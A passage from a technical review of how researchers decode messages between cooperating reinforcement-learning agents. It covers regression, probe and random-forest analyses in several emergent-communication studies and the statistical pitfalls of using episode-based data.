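The loss is smallest when the agents spread their probability evenly over the compatible pairs. Since P depends on α, and α depends on the replies, this loss trained the replies to help select compatible actions, regardless of what the agents saw. Its influence was strongest early in training, because β fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first 5,000 of 500,000 episodes.

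The agents did much better with SYNC in unseen rooms, and came fairly close to a central controller that sees through both cameras:

| | Successful episodes | Probability on incompatible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choice, no messages | 16.4% | 0.815 |
| Independent choice, with messages | 32.8% | 0.647 |
| SYNC, with messages | 58.7% | 0.310 |
| Central controller | 64.8% | 0.075 |

The coordination loss accounts for part of the gain. Without it, SYNC agents succeeded in 48.8 percent of episodes.

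### The three models

For the regressions, Jain and colleagues ran SYNC agents for 1,000 episodes in the five test rooms and recorded 159,380 steps. They again modelled only one agent, agent 1. The paper numbers the agents 1 and 2, so here t₁ and t₂ are their talk weights and r₁ and r₂ are their reply weights. As before, each is the weight on the first vocabulary item.

The models predict whether agent 1 sees the television, whether it will pass, and whether it will move with the television. The table gives the coefficients, with bootstrap standard errors in brackets.

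| Term | Sees the television | Will pass | Will move with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | −2.62 (0.33) | −7.55 (0.09) | 2.71 (0.05) |
| t₁ | 6.93 (0.52) | 2.69 (0.09) | 0.39 (0.06) |
| t₂ | not included | −2.20 (0.08) | 0.28 (0.06) |
| r₁ | 3.35 (0.38) | −1.72 (0.07) | −3.34 (0.06) |
| r₂ | not included | 9.98 (0.11) | −3.37 (0.06) |
| t₁ × r₁ | −8.44 (0.62) | not included | not included |

The printed formula for the sighting model multiplies the coefficient for r₁ by the talk weight t₁. Jain and colleagues repeat this in the conference supplement, but it must be a misprint, because a regression can't estimate two separate coefficients for the same input.

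Failed episodes probably supply most of the data. If agents fail in 41.3 percent of episodes and each failure lasts 250 steps, about two thirds of all steps come from failures. When Jain and colleagues summarised which actions the agents combine, they averaged within each episode first so that long episodes would not count more. They don't mention doing this for the regressions, so the coefficients may fit struggling agents better than successful ones.

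### A talk weight that changes direction

The sighting model contains an interaction term, the product of the talk weight and the reply weight. Such a term lets the effect of one input depend on the value of another. The four extreme messages give these results:

| Talk weight t₁ | Reply weight r₁ | Log-odds | Probability that agent 1 sees the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.62 | 0.07 |
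| 1 | 0 | 4.31 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.78 | 0.31 |

With a reply weight of 0, a high talk weight makes it almost certain that the agent sees the television. With a reply weight of 1, a high talk weight makes it less likely. For any reply weight, the log-odds change with the talk weight at a rate of

6.93 − 8.44r₁

This is zero when the reply weight r₁ is 0.821. Below that value, a larger talk weight goes with higher odds of seeing the television, and above it with lower odds. Likewise, the rate for the reply weight is 3.35 − 8.44t₁, which changes sign at a talk weight of about 0.40. So neither weight can be interpreted on its own as a sign of whether an agent sees the television.

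A model without the product term would miss most of this. If the agent sent the four extreme messages equally often, it would see the television in 53 percent of the steps with a reply weight of 0 and 49 percent of those with a reply weight of 1. Looked at alone, the reply weight would seem almost unrelated to whether the agent sees the television. The distance and sighting models in the lifting study had no product term, so they could not have revealed a code like this.

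The reversal is less certain than the weakening. At a reply weight of 1, the rate is 6.93 − 8.44 = −1.51. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, its standard error would be about 0.81, and zero would be just inside the 95 percent interval. Errors in a coefficient and its interaction term usually run in opposite directions, which would reduce the standard error, but Jain and colleagues do not publish the covariance needed to check. The reversal also matters only if agents often send reply weights above 0.821.

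*Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) introduced the context independence score to measure whether symbols depend on context. A code in which the reply weight reverses the talk weight would score badly, but that would not make it unsystematic. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) tested seven measures on codes they had designed. In one code, a symbol x stands for a box, and another symbol negates it, so the two together stand for a circle. The negation symbol refers to no set of objects, but the code is perfectly regular. Most of the measures, including context independence, gave low scores to at least some regular codes of this kind. Only tree reconstruction error, which measures how well a fitted rule for combining symbols can rebuild the messages, gave all of them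 high scores.

A high reply weight works a little like negation here, but a simpler possibility is that the reply weight mainly reflects what the agents are about to do. The agent sends its talk message first, and its reply can depend on what the partner has just sent. The talk weight may be associated with seeing the television when the agents are carrying it but not when one of them is repositioning itself. If so, the regression would need an interaction term even if neither agent ever combined the two messages to work out what its partner sees.

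### Reply weights and the next action

The reply weights have much simpler relationships with actions. With both talk weights at 0, the other two models give:

| Reply weight r₁ | Reply weight r₂ | Agent 1 passes | Agent 1 moves with the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05% | 94% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 35% |
| 0 | 1 | 92% | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 2% |

Agent 1 is most likely to move with the television when both reply weights are small. The model's two reply coefficients are almost identical, −3.34 and −3.37, which suits an action both agents must take together. Jain and colleagues interpret an especially small reply weight as a sign that the sender is ready to move the television. The talk weights matter much less. Raising t₁ from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, while lowering either reply weight from 1 to 0 multiplies them by 28 or 29.

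Whether agent 1 passes depends mainly on its partner's reply weight, r₂. Each increase of 0.1 in r₂ multiplies the odds of passing by exp(0.998), or about 2.7. When the other weights are 0, increasing r₂ from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of passing from 0.05 percent to 0.14 percent, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 raises the probability from 81 percent to 92 percent.

The table's row for r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1 is impossible, because the probabilities of passing and of moving with the television add up to 126 percent and an agent can't do both in the same step. As in the lifting study, the inconsistency comes from fitting the models separately. A multinomial logistic regression, which models all the possible actions at once, would have kept the total at 100 percent. The agents may rarely send this combination, but it is the one that should make agent 1 pass, so the 92 percent deserves some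 caution.

### One agent's "wish"

Jain and colleagues suggest that when r₂ is large, agent 2 is communicating that it "wishes" agent 1 to pass, which leaves room for a repositioning move. They write that agent 1 makes this move, but an agent that passes stays where it is, so they presumably mean agent 2.

The coefficient supports only the claim that, among steps with the same t₁, t₂ and r₁, agent 1 is more likely to pass in those with a larger r₂. The model includes no variables for where agent 2 is, what it sees or what it does next.

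The coefficient is as consistent with a large weight meaning "I am about to turn" as with it meaning "please pass." Under the task's rules, if agent 1 passes and the actions are compatible, agent 2 must be moving by itself, turning, or passing too. Jain and colleagues could have checked part of their interpretation by predicting agent 2's own action from r₂, to see whether it repositions itself after sending a large weight.

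Incompatible actions would be especially useful for testing whose action the weight follows. There should be many of them, because SYNC agents still put 31 percent of their probability on incompatible pairs. If r₂ was large when agent 1 passed but agent 2 did not reposition itself, the weight would seem to follow the partner's action. If r₂ was large when agent 2 turned but agent 1 failed to pass, the weight would seem to follow the sender's own action.

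### Message or control input

According to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022), most of the literature treats messages as additional observations, which agents feed into their policies, their estimates of future reward, or both. The receiver in SYNC uses replies this way too, but they also affect its action through α.

This second route changes how to read the coefficients, because agent 1's own reply also enters the calculation of α and so can directly affect agent 1's own action. In the lifting study, an agent's reply and its action in the same step were related only through common causes. The talk messages have no direct route to α, so even the large gap between the talk and reply coefficients in the moving model is roughly what one would expect from the architecture.

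However, the wiring does not determine the code, because training settled which replies favour which patterns and what the agents do in each pattern. Training could also have produced a network that ignores the replies and always gives the same α. The agents could still have coordinated, because they share random numbers. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two agents that had to choose opposite actions. The agents sometimes chose the same action when they had separate random numbers, but settled on the valid pairs without exchanging messages when they had a shared random signal.

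Coordinated actions are therefore weak evidence of communication in such a system. Jain and colleagues did not test SYNC agents with the shared random numbers but no messages, a comparison that would have shown how much the messages add. The regressions do suggest that the replies matter, because random numbers independent of the messages could not by themselves make agent 1 pass more often after a large r₂.

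A shared random signal is purely a control input because it affects what the agents do but carries no information about what either of them perceives. The replies are probably best described as both messages and control inputs, since r₁ helps predict whether agent 1 sees the television. The distinction is also blurred in other systems. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a design in which gradients from the receivers' policies adjust the senders' messages, so training shapes what the messages contain by how they affect action. SYNC shortens the path from message to action.

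The coefficient of 9.98 therefore combines a learned code with a built-in connection, so it does not measure how much better these agents communicate than the ones that lifted the television. A researcher could study part of that connection without regression by feeding a grid of reply weights into the small network and recording the α it produces for each. This would show which patterns each pair of replies favours, but not what the patterns mean. Each agent computes its policy for a pattern from its current belief, so the same pattern may lead it to pass in one situation and turn in another.

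## Other decoders of messages and hidden states

The furniture studies used regression coefficients to describe learned messages. Most other researchers who decode such messages report accuracy, the share of new cases in which a fitted model gives the right answer. Accuracy is easier to understand than a coefficient, but it means little without a baseline, the accuracy a model can reach without the messages. If the target is out of sight in 90 percent of time steps, a model that always answers "out of sight" is right 90 percent of the time.

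For the same code, accuracy can be very high when a model predicts messages from facts but low when it predicts facts from messages.

### Private values in a bargaining game

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each round had up to five items of each type, and each agent had a private value for each type, from 0 to 10. The agents took turns making hidden proposals and sending strings of symbols with no preset meaning, until one accepted the other's latest proposal. Because the proposals were hidden, the agents could learn about each other only from the symbols. Each agent's reward was the value of its own share in selfish pairs and the total value of both shares in prosocial pairs.

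To decode the symbols, Cao and colleagues trained one recurrent network to read the transcript and another to read the item pool. Nine linear classifiers then used the combined output to predict each agent's three values and the three numbers in the accepted proposal. The researchers used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. In one baseline, they replaced both the transcript and the item pool with zeros, and in the other, they replaced only the transcript.

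| Predicted | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs | Both inputs empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's values | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| Agent B's values | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| Accepted proposal | 94% | 80% | 17% |
| Accepted proposal, from the item pool alone | 94% | 57% | |

The messages contribute nothing to the 94 percent accuracy for selfish pairs, the highest in the table. Selfish agents ask for all the items on every turn, so the item pool is enough to predict the proposal. Accuracy is lower for prosocial pairs, but the messages raise it by 23 points. Without the second baseline, selfish agents would have seemed to communicate better than prosocial ones.

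In prosocial pairs, only agent B's values are easy to decode. Agent A, which moves first, sends nearly the same string whatever its values are. Cao and colleagues conclude that B had become the speaker and that A listened, compared B's values with its own and worked out the best division. The rewards alone would have provided little evidence of this, because prosocial pairs earned 99 percent of the best possible joint reward with the symbols and 95 percent without any communication.

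Measuring the first baseline was also better than calculating it. If the private values were uniform between 0 and 10, as the paper says, a constant guess would be right about 9 percent of the time. The measured baseline was 20 percent, so some values were probably more common than others. The 25 percent for selfish agent B would have looked like a real signal against a baseline of 9 percent.

### Item positions in a foraging game

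*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logistic regression to decode one-symbol messages. The agents occupy a five-by-five grid and see only the three-by-three area around themselves. In one game, two items have different scores, and each agent can see the score of only one. Both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. In another game, the items appear at different times, and the agents must collect them in order of appearance. At each step an agent can send one of four symbols, but in the second game a symbol arrives only if the agents are on neighbouring squares.

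The researchers chained together all the symbols an agent sent in an episode and used the chain to predict facts about the items. Many of these facts have more than two possible values, so the researchers fitted "one-vs-rest" models. Five possible horizontal positions, for example, require five logistic regressions, each separating one position from the other four. The prediction is the position with the highest probability. The researchers fitted each decoder to 3,500 chains and tested it on 1,500.

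In the first game, they decoded an item's score (in ten ranges), its horizontal position (five values) and its vertical position (two values). In the second, they decoded the time when an item appeared (six values), its horizontal position (five values) and its vertical position (four values). The accuracies were above chance in both games. In the second game, the agents could move and meet only after all the items had appeared, so the result for time shows that their symbols carried information about past events.

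The results for position are harder to interpret because the chain covers the whole episode, and in a successful episode of the first game both agents end up at the higher-scoring item. Symbols that depended only on where the sender was standing would therefore help predict where that item was. A decoder that used only the symbols sent before the agents reached the item would be a better test.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also compared giving the regression the symbols as the numbers 0 to 3 with giving it each symbol's embedding, the 16 numbers that the receiving agent associates with that symbol. Embeddings gave higher accuracy, and the researchers suggest that they encode more meaningful features. But an embedding is a fixed translation of the symbol, so it can't contain more information about the item. A simpler explanation is that the numbers 0 to 3 force the effect of symbol 3 to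 be three times that of symbol 1, while embeddings let each symbol have its own effect. One-hot vectors would do the same, so comparing them with the embeddings would show whether the learned numbers improve accuracy any further.

A decoder for one agent may also be useless for another. Agents that trained with only one partner succeeded with that partner in 98.7 percent of episodes, but with a copy of themselves in only 6.5 percent. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's code but not its own. When three agents trained together, success with a copy rose to 94.4 percent. Fitting a separate decoder to each agent is therefore safer than pooling their messages. The furniture-lifting agents shared almost all their parameters, so modelling only one of them was less risky.

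### A navigator and an agent with a map

*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) studies two agents with different knowledge. The navigator has to find coloured cylinders in a set order in a simulated building. It knows the colour of its current goal but sees only what is in front of its camera. The other agent, the oracle, has no body. It has a map that shows all the goals and the navigator's position and heading, but it does not know which goal the navigator is looking for.

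At every step the agents exchange two rounds of messages, then the navigator moves forward, turns left or right, or declares that it has found the goal. A wrong declaration ends the episode. In the unstructured version, each message is two numbers that can take any value. In the structured version, each message is a pair of message weights, one for each symbol in a vocabulary of two, as in the furniture-lifting study.

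Patel and colleagues trained the agents on episodes with three goals and tested them on 1,000 other episodes. The table shows the percentage of goals found. The last column also accounts for how direct the navigator's path was.

| | One goal | Two goals | Three goals | Three goals, adjusted for path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 56 | 39 | 26 | 16 |
| Random unstructured messages | 59 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
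| Random structured messages | 50 | 31 | 24 | 16 |
| Unstructured messages | 87 | 77 | 63 | 39 |
| Structured messages | 85 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| One agent with camera and map | 89 | 80 | 70 | 52 |

The random messages had the same mean and variance as the real ones but no connection to the situation. With them, the navigator did about as well as without an oracle, which is evidence of positive listening.

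Structured messages also worked better in episodes with more goals than the agents had trained on, though the paper is inconsistent about how much better. With four goals, agents using structured messages found 63 percent of them according to the main text and 50 percent according to the appendix. Agents using unstructured messages found 41 percent according to both.

### The same facts in two directions

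Patel and colleagues used linear probes to predict facts from the unstructured messages. A probe on the navigator's first message predicted the goal's colour, out of eight, 69.7 percent of the time. They also divided the angle between the navigator's heading and the goal into four equal ranges, ignoring whether the goal was to the left or right. A probe on the oracle's second message predicted the correct range 58 percent of the time.

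Patel and colleagues compare the 58 percent with a chance level of 25 percent, which assumes that the four ranges are equally common. A navigator that walks toward its goal should have the goal in front of it more often than behind, so the real baseline is probably higher. The share of steps in the most common range would have been a fairer baseline.

For the structured messages, they reversed the direction of prediction. They sorted the message weights into three symbols: low (below 0.2), middle (0.2 to 0.8) and high (above 0.8). They then used the facts to predict the symbol with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Given the colour of the goal, the forest predicted the navigator's first symbol almost perfectly.

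These structured messages identify the colour less well. The navigator sends one symbol for red, white and black goals and another for the other five colours, so a symbol only narrows down the colour. If the eight colours are equally common, a listener that names one colour for each symbol can be right at most 25 percent of the time, which is the figure to compare with 69.7 percent.

The coarse code does little harm in this task. If there is only one goal, the oracle can find it on the map without knowing its colour. If there are two goals with different colours chosen at random, they belong to different groups about 54 percent of the time, and the oracle can then tell from the symbol which one is current. Patel and colleagues checked whether this mattered by predicting the oracle's reply from the position of the current goal. The forest predicted the reply correctly 84 percent of the time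 when the two goals were in different groups and 76 percent when they were in the same group. This is good evidence that the oracle uses the navigator's symbol, because its reply follows the current goal more closely when the symbol identifies that goal.

### Where the goal is and what the navigator does

Patel and colleagues also plotted the goal's position, from the navigator's point of view, for each symbol the oracle sent in the second round. The low symbol mostly went with goals behind the navigator or otherwise out of its view. The middle symbol went with goals close in front, and the high symbol with goals farther ahead. A random forest predicted the symbol from the goal's coordinates with about 89 percent accuracy. The researchers had balanced the three symbols in the data, so the baseline was 33 percent.

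Patel and colleagues also looked for other content and found no strong signal. The oracle's messages did not seem to contain the best next action or the colour of the goal, and the navigator's did not seem to contain a direction or whether the goal was in view. These negative results make the positive ones more convincing, because they show that the method does not find a meaning for every message. The researchers did not interpret the navigator's second message, because no later part of the network uses the oracle's updated belief, but a probe might still have found information in that message.

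The next table shows what the navigator did after each symbol from the oracle, as a percentage of its actions.

| Oracle's symbol | Typical goal position | Declares "found" | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | behind or out of view | 0.8 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 30.6 |
| Middle | close in front | 0.3 | 52.2 | 28.7 | 18.8 |
| High | farther ahead | 0.0 | 63.4 | 18.9 | 17.7 |

Patel and colleagues take these differences as a sign that the symbols influence the navigator. The table is weak evidence for this, because the position of the goal affects both the oracle's symbol and the navigator's camera image. A navigator that saw its goal far ahead would probably move forward even without a message. If the navigator relied on the symbols to decide when it had arrived, it should declare "found" most often after the middle symbol, but the first column of percentages shows that it does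 so more often after the low one.

Patel and colleagues ran two further tests of how the navigator behaves when the goal is in view. In one, the oracle sent random messages whenever the navigator could see the goal, and overall performance did not change. In the other, the researchers put an incorrect goal in the building but left the oracle's map unchanged. The share of goals found fell to 29 percent, and the path-adjusted score fell to 7 percent. They conclude that the navigator ignores the oracle and relies on its camera once the goal is visible.

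The oracle's symbols vary with the goal's position even when the goal is visible. A decoder fitted only to those steps could therefore be very accurate about messages that have no effect. Such messages would show positive signaling without positive listening.

The oracle uses two of its three symbols mainly for goals in front of the navigator, which is puzzling because the navigator seems to need them least there. Patel and colleagues suggest that precise information may be more useful when the goal is ahead. This is consistent with the two tests if walls or furniture hide many of those goals. The plots mark the angle that the camera covers, but a goal within that angle may still be hidden.

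### Rules that hold without exception

In the random-forest analysis, a person still had to look at the plots and put the pattern into words. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, tried to automate more of this work. Their speakers describe an image in ten symbols, and their listeners have to pick the image out of a set of candidates. The algorithm has four steps:

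1. Group the messages by one property of the image, such as the first shape in it.
2. Within each group, find the positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions vary together, record their symbols as a combination.
4. Discard the positions that have the same symbol in every group.

The researchers applied it to simple images of two shapes, with 100 possible combinations of shapes and spatial relationship. For one set of speakers, seven of the ten positions in their messages never changed, so only three could carry information. If both shapes were filled squares, the last of the three positions always contained symbol 10. If one was a filled square and the other a filled circle, all three positions contained symbol 10, so the message showed that both shapes were filled but not which was which. No position depended on whether one shape was above or beside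 the other. This probably helps explain why listeners chose the right image only 23.5 percent of the time.

These rules are easier to read than a table of coefficients, and the algorithm can find combinations of symbols that a regression would miss without the right product term. But like Patel and colleagues' forests, it works from facts to symbols. A symbol that is present in every message about filled squares may also be present in most messages about other shapes, and the fourth step removes it only if it never varies. The algorithm also makes little allowance for exceptions, so Vanderplaetse and colleagues had to discard any message that made up less than 15 percent of a speaker's messages for a given combination. A logistic regression can instead give a pattern with exceptions a smaller coefficient.

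The method also lacks a baseline for chance agreement. Suppose a position contains one of two symbols at random, whatever the image shows. In a group of three messages, all three will have the same symbol there 25 percent of the time, and the algorithm will find a rule that does not exist. In a group of ten, this happens about 0.2 percent of the time, so false rules are mainly a risk for rare properties, which have small groups.

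This may matter for the second set of images, photographs of people, animals and round objects with 96 attributes. The algorithm found 12 to 25 rules per speaker, compared with 6 to 10 for the simple shapes. Yet the similarity between two photographs was almost uncorrelated with the similarity between their messages. Vanderplaetse and colleagues think each message stands for one whole concept, such as skateboarding. Some of the rules could also be coincidences, and rerunning the algorithm after shuffling the attributes among the photographs would show how many to expect by chance.

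### An eavesdropper without the facts

All these methods need a record of the facts. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, asked what an eavesdropper could learn from the messages and actions alone. In their example, a speaker knows which square of a grid is the goal, and a listener has to walk there. The eavesdropper knows the rules and sees the message and the listener's moves, but not the goal or the listener's starting point.

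The eavesdropper can still narrow down the goal by assuming that both agents act optimally. Suppose the listener starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid and moves right twice and then up. The goal must be at least two columns to the right of the start and at least one row above it, or some of the moves would have been wasted. This leaves only six possible goals. If the same message comes before different moves in another episode, the eavesdropper can keep only the squares that fit both episodes.

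Cope and McBurney similarly trained a neural network to predict the goal from the message on a grid of five by five squares. The network also predicts the listener's starting point from the message and the moves. A simulation then computes the moves an optimal listener would make if these predictions were right, and training adjusts the network to make the simulated moves match the real ones. The network never receives the correct goal. After training, it predicted the goal exactly for 12 of the 25 squares, was one step off for another 12, and was two steps off for the last.

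Guessing at random would be right for one square in 25, so this is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose which message stood for each goal, so the messages were not emergent, and the simulated listener used the same policy as the real one. The paper is also unclear about the messages. It describes them as four-bit strings, of which there are only 16, but says that each of the 25 goals had its own message. If some goals shared a message, the network could not have named more than 16 goals correctly.

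The method would be hard to apply to the furniture-lifting agents because they are far from optimal. They often tried to lift the television when they could not succeed, and an eavesdropper who assumed that every attempt was sensible would conclude that both agents were in position. The method also can't show that agents have a purpose, since it assumes that they are trying to maximise their reward.

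### A partner's state in the hidden activity

A probe can also read the activity inside an agent's network, which can show whether the information in a message has reached the receiver. The furniture regressions could not show this.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, designed a small game that suits this purpose well. Each of two agents has a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a context number that is also private. An episode lasts ten steps. At each step an agent chooses two actions, one that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's. In both cases the correct action is

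(state + the agent's own context + step number) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. An agent sees its own state only at step 0 and has to remember it. It never sees its partner's state. At each step it can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and the partner receives the symbol one step later.

Each agent has a recurrent network whose memory is a list of 128 numbers. After training, Wu and Xiao froze the network and fitted logistic probes that predicted one of the two private states from these numbers, with separate results for each step. They used L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. An ordinary regression with 128 inputs could fit accidental patterns in the data, and the penalty discourages this by keeping the coefficients small.

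They repeated the analysis on ten independently trained pairs. The probe recovered an agent's own state with 1.000 accuracy at every step. For the partner's state, accuracy was 0.334 at step 0, almost exactly the one in three expected from guessing, and 0.999 by step 2.

The measurement at step 0 is a good baseline because it uses the same network and the same kind of probe, before any message has arrived. The two agents' states in this game are also independent, and each agent can learn the other's state only through messages. In the furniture studies, by contrast, an agent might have known that its partner was ready because both could see the television.

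The agents' actions show that they use this information. They chose the correct action for the partner's state 91.1 percent of the time with messages and 33.3 percent without. If the average covers all ten steps, the highest possible score is about 93.3 percent, because at step 0 an agent can only guess. However, when Wu and Xiao gave the agents context numbers that had never appeared in training, the agents' actions were close to chance, even though the probes could still decode the partner's state from the hidden activity.

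Another of their probes shows that a fairly high accuracy can be misleading. In one version of the game, each agent received a copy of its own previous symbol, and in 25 percent of cases the environment replaced the copy with a random symbol. Wu and Xiao tried to predict from the hidden activity whether this had happened. The probe was right 92.8 percent of the time for the copy that the agent had just received. It was also right 70 percent of the time for the symbol that the agent was about to send, even though any replacement was still to come and the network could not contain any trace of it. Always answering "not replaced" would have been right 75 percent of the time. Wu and Xiao attribute the shortfall to overfitting, meaning that the probe had learned accidental patterns despite the penalty.

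They also found that codes differed between training runs. When they paired a sender from one run with a receiver from another, the sender's symbols improved the receiver's first estimate of its state by only 0.001 on average. Over whole episodes, messages did more harm than good in 51 of the 90 combinations. A decoder would have to be refitted for each run, as with the foraging agents.

Jain and colleagues could have used a similar design by fitting probes to an agent's belief before the talk round, between the two rounds and after the reply round. This could show when information about the partner's position arrives. The baseline would be well above chance, because the agents can often infer something about each other from earlier steps, but an increase within a single step could only come from the messages.

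### Linear and flexible decoders

The studies used very different models and held them to different standards:

| Study | Predicted | From | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | private values, accepted proposal | transcript and item pool | recurrent networks with linear classifiers | empty inputs, item pool alone |
| Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues | item score, position and time | chain of symbols | logistic regression | chance |
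| Patel and colleagues, unstructured | goal colour and angle | two numbers | linear probe | chance (for angle) |
| Patel and colleagues, structured | symbol | goal colour or position | random forest | equal guessing on balanced data |
| Vanderplaetse and colleagues | constant symbols | image properties | search for exact rules | none |
| Cope and McBurney | hidden goal | message and actions | neural network with a simulated listener | none |
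| Wu and Xiao | own and partner's state | hidden activity | regularised logistic regression | same probe before any message |

The main advantage of a linear decoder is that people can read its coefficients. It can also compute little by itself, so if it succeeds, its input must contain the information in a fairly simple form.

The disadvantage of logistic regression is that it can miss a perfectly regular code. In the oracle's structured messages, for example, a low weight goes with a goal behind the navigator, a middle weight with one close in front, and a high weight with one farther ahead. As an invented example, suppose a researcher uses the weight to predict whether the goal is close. The three weights are equally common, and the goal is close in 10 percent of steps with a weight of 0, 70 percent with a weight of 0.5, and 10 percent with a weight of 1. A logistic regression can only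 make the log-odds rise or fall steadily with the weight, so the best coefficient is zero. The model would predict 30 percent for every message, although the middle weight is highly informative.

The distance model in the furniture-lifting study has the same limitation, so it could not have revealed a peak in the middle of the range. Sorting the weights into bins, as Patel and colleagues did, or adding the square of the weight as another input would fix this and keep the model readable. The product term in the furniture-moving study similarly let the model represent a code in which one weight changed the effect of another.

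Random forests and neural networks can find such patterns even when no one suspects them in advance. But they have no single coefficient for a message's contribution, and researchers usually need plots or further tests to find out what they have learned. They can also score highly by using inputs other than the messages, as Cao and colleagues' decoder did with the item pool, or by fitting accidental patterns. Researchers can check for accidental patterns with a control task, in which the same decoder is trained on arbitrary labels.

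Fitting both kinds of decoder to the same messages in the same direction would be informative. If a random forest did no better than a logistic regression on new episodes, the regression's coefficients would probably describe the code adequately. Patel and colleagues changed the model, the direction and the type of message at once, so we can't tell from their accuracies how much a linear decoder would have missed.

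The receiver's network is a useful guide to how flexible a decoder should be. The furniture-lifting agents pass each message through two small layers that can respond to a peak in the middle of the range or to a combination of weights. A logistic regression may therefore miss information that the receiver can use, while a much larger network may find information that the receiver can't extract.

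## Statistical errors that make a message look meaningful

A regression can show a strong and precise link between a message and a fact even when the message has little to do with that fact. Some causes of this error are specific to data recorded in episodes, where each time step closely resembles the one before, and others can affect any probe. Most are fairly easy to check for, because a simulator can produce as many new episodes as the researcher wants.

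### Steps from the same episode

Jain and colleagues counted each of their 143,401 time steps in the training rooms as a separate observation. But an agent that sees the television at one step will usually still see it at the next, so the second step adds little information.

Suppose an episode has m steps, a quantity has variance σ² at each step, and any two steps have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum over the episode consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

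Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the episode's average:

Var(average) = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the steps were independent, this would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the number of independent steps that would be equally informative.

The episodes in the training rooms average 53 steps. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be about 11.5, and the 143,401 steps would carry about as much information as 12,500 independent ones. Standard errors that ignored this would be too small by a factor of about 3.4. The problem is worse in the unseen rooms because episodes there are longer, averaging 151 steps. The same ρ would give a design effect of 31, so the 201,738 steps from those rooms would carry about as much information as 6,500 independent ones, less than the smaller dataset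 from the training rooms.

For a regression coefficient, the design effect also depends on how the input behaves. In a linear regression with episodes of equal length it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ_x ρ_u

where ρ_x is the correlation of the input within an episode and ρ_u is the correlation of the errors. Logistic regression behaves similarly. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) has an example with groups of ten observations and an error correlation of 0.771. The design effect is 7.94 for an input that stays constant within each group, but only 0.23 for an input that varies only within groups, because the shared error cancels out when the comparison takes place inside a group. A talk weight that rises when the agent finds the television and then stays high is probably closer to the constant input.

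The usual remedy is to resample whole episodes. The researcher draws 2,687 episodes at random, with replacement, from the original 2,687 and refits the model. After a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of each coefficient across the refits is its standard error. Drawing individual steps instead would break up the episodes and give roughly the same answer as treating the steps as independent. Researchers can also use a formula for "clustered" standard errors, which adds up the errors within each episode before squaring them. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) is a practical guide to these methods.

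Jain and colleagues do not state whether their bootstrap resampled steps or episodes, but their results suggest episodes. If the steps were independent, the standard errors should be about 16 percent smaller in the unseen rooms, which have more data. Instead, all twelve are 1.3 to 3.2 times as large. Resampling individual steps would be unlikely to produce this increase unless the messages varied much less in the unseen rooms.

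Some of the standard errors still look too small. When an input lies between 0 and 1, each independent step adds only limited information about its coefficient, so the standard error from n steps can't normally fall below 4/√n. That minimum is 0.0106 for the training rooms, but the pickup model has standard errors of 0.006 and 0.007 for the four individual message weights. Weights that vary mostly within episodes could explain this, and so could rescaled inputs. Rescaling could also explain why that model misses the base rate.

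Episodes in the same room are not fully independent either, since they share a layout. To support a claim about living rooms in general, the researcher should resample rooms. The lifting study had only ten unseen rooms and the moving study only five test rooms, so the standard errors would be rough.

### Trends that messages and facts share

In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The study satirized a common error, as The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains. Two quantities that change slowly can rise or fall together for a while by chance, and this looks like strong evidence in standard tests because they assume that every time point is independent.

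Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. The standard test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Testing on held-out data from the same session did not prevent this error. When the held-out trials were scattered at random, the neurons appeared to improve the predictions in every simulation. When the held-out trials were consecutive, the neurons still appeared to improve them in 54 percent of simulations for a variable that switched between two values and 92 percent for one that drifted. Harris therefore defines a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment. For trained agents, a repeat is an episode, so the held-out data should be whole episodes.

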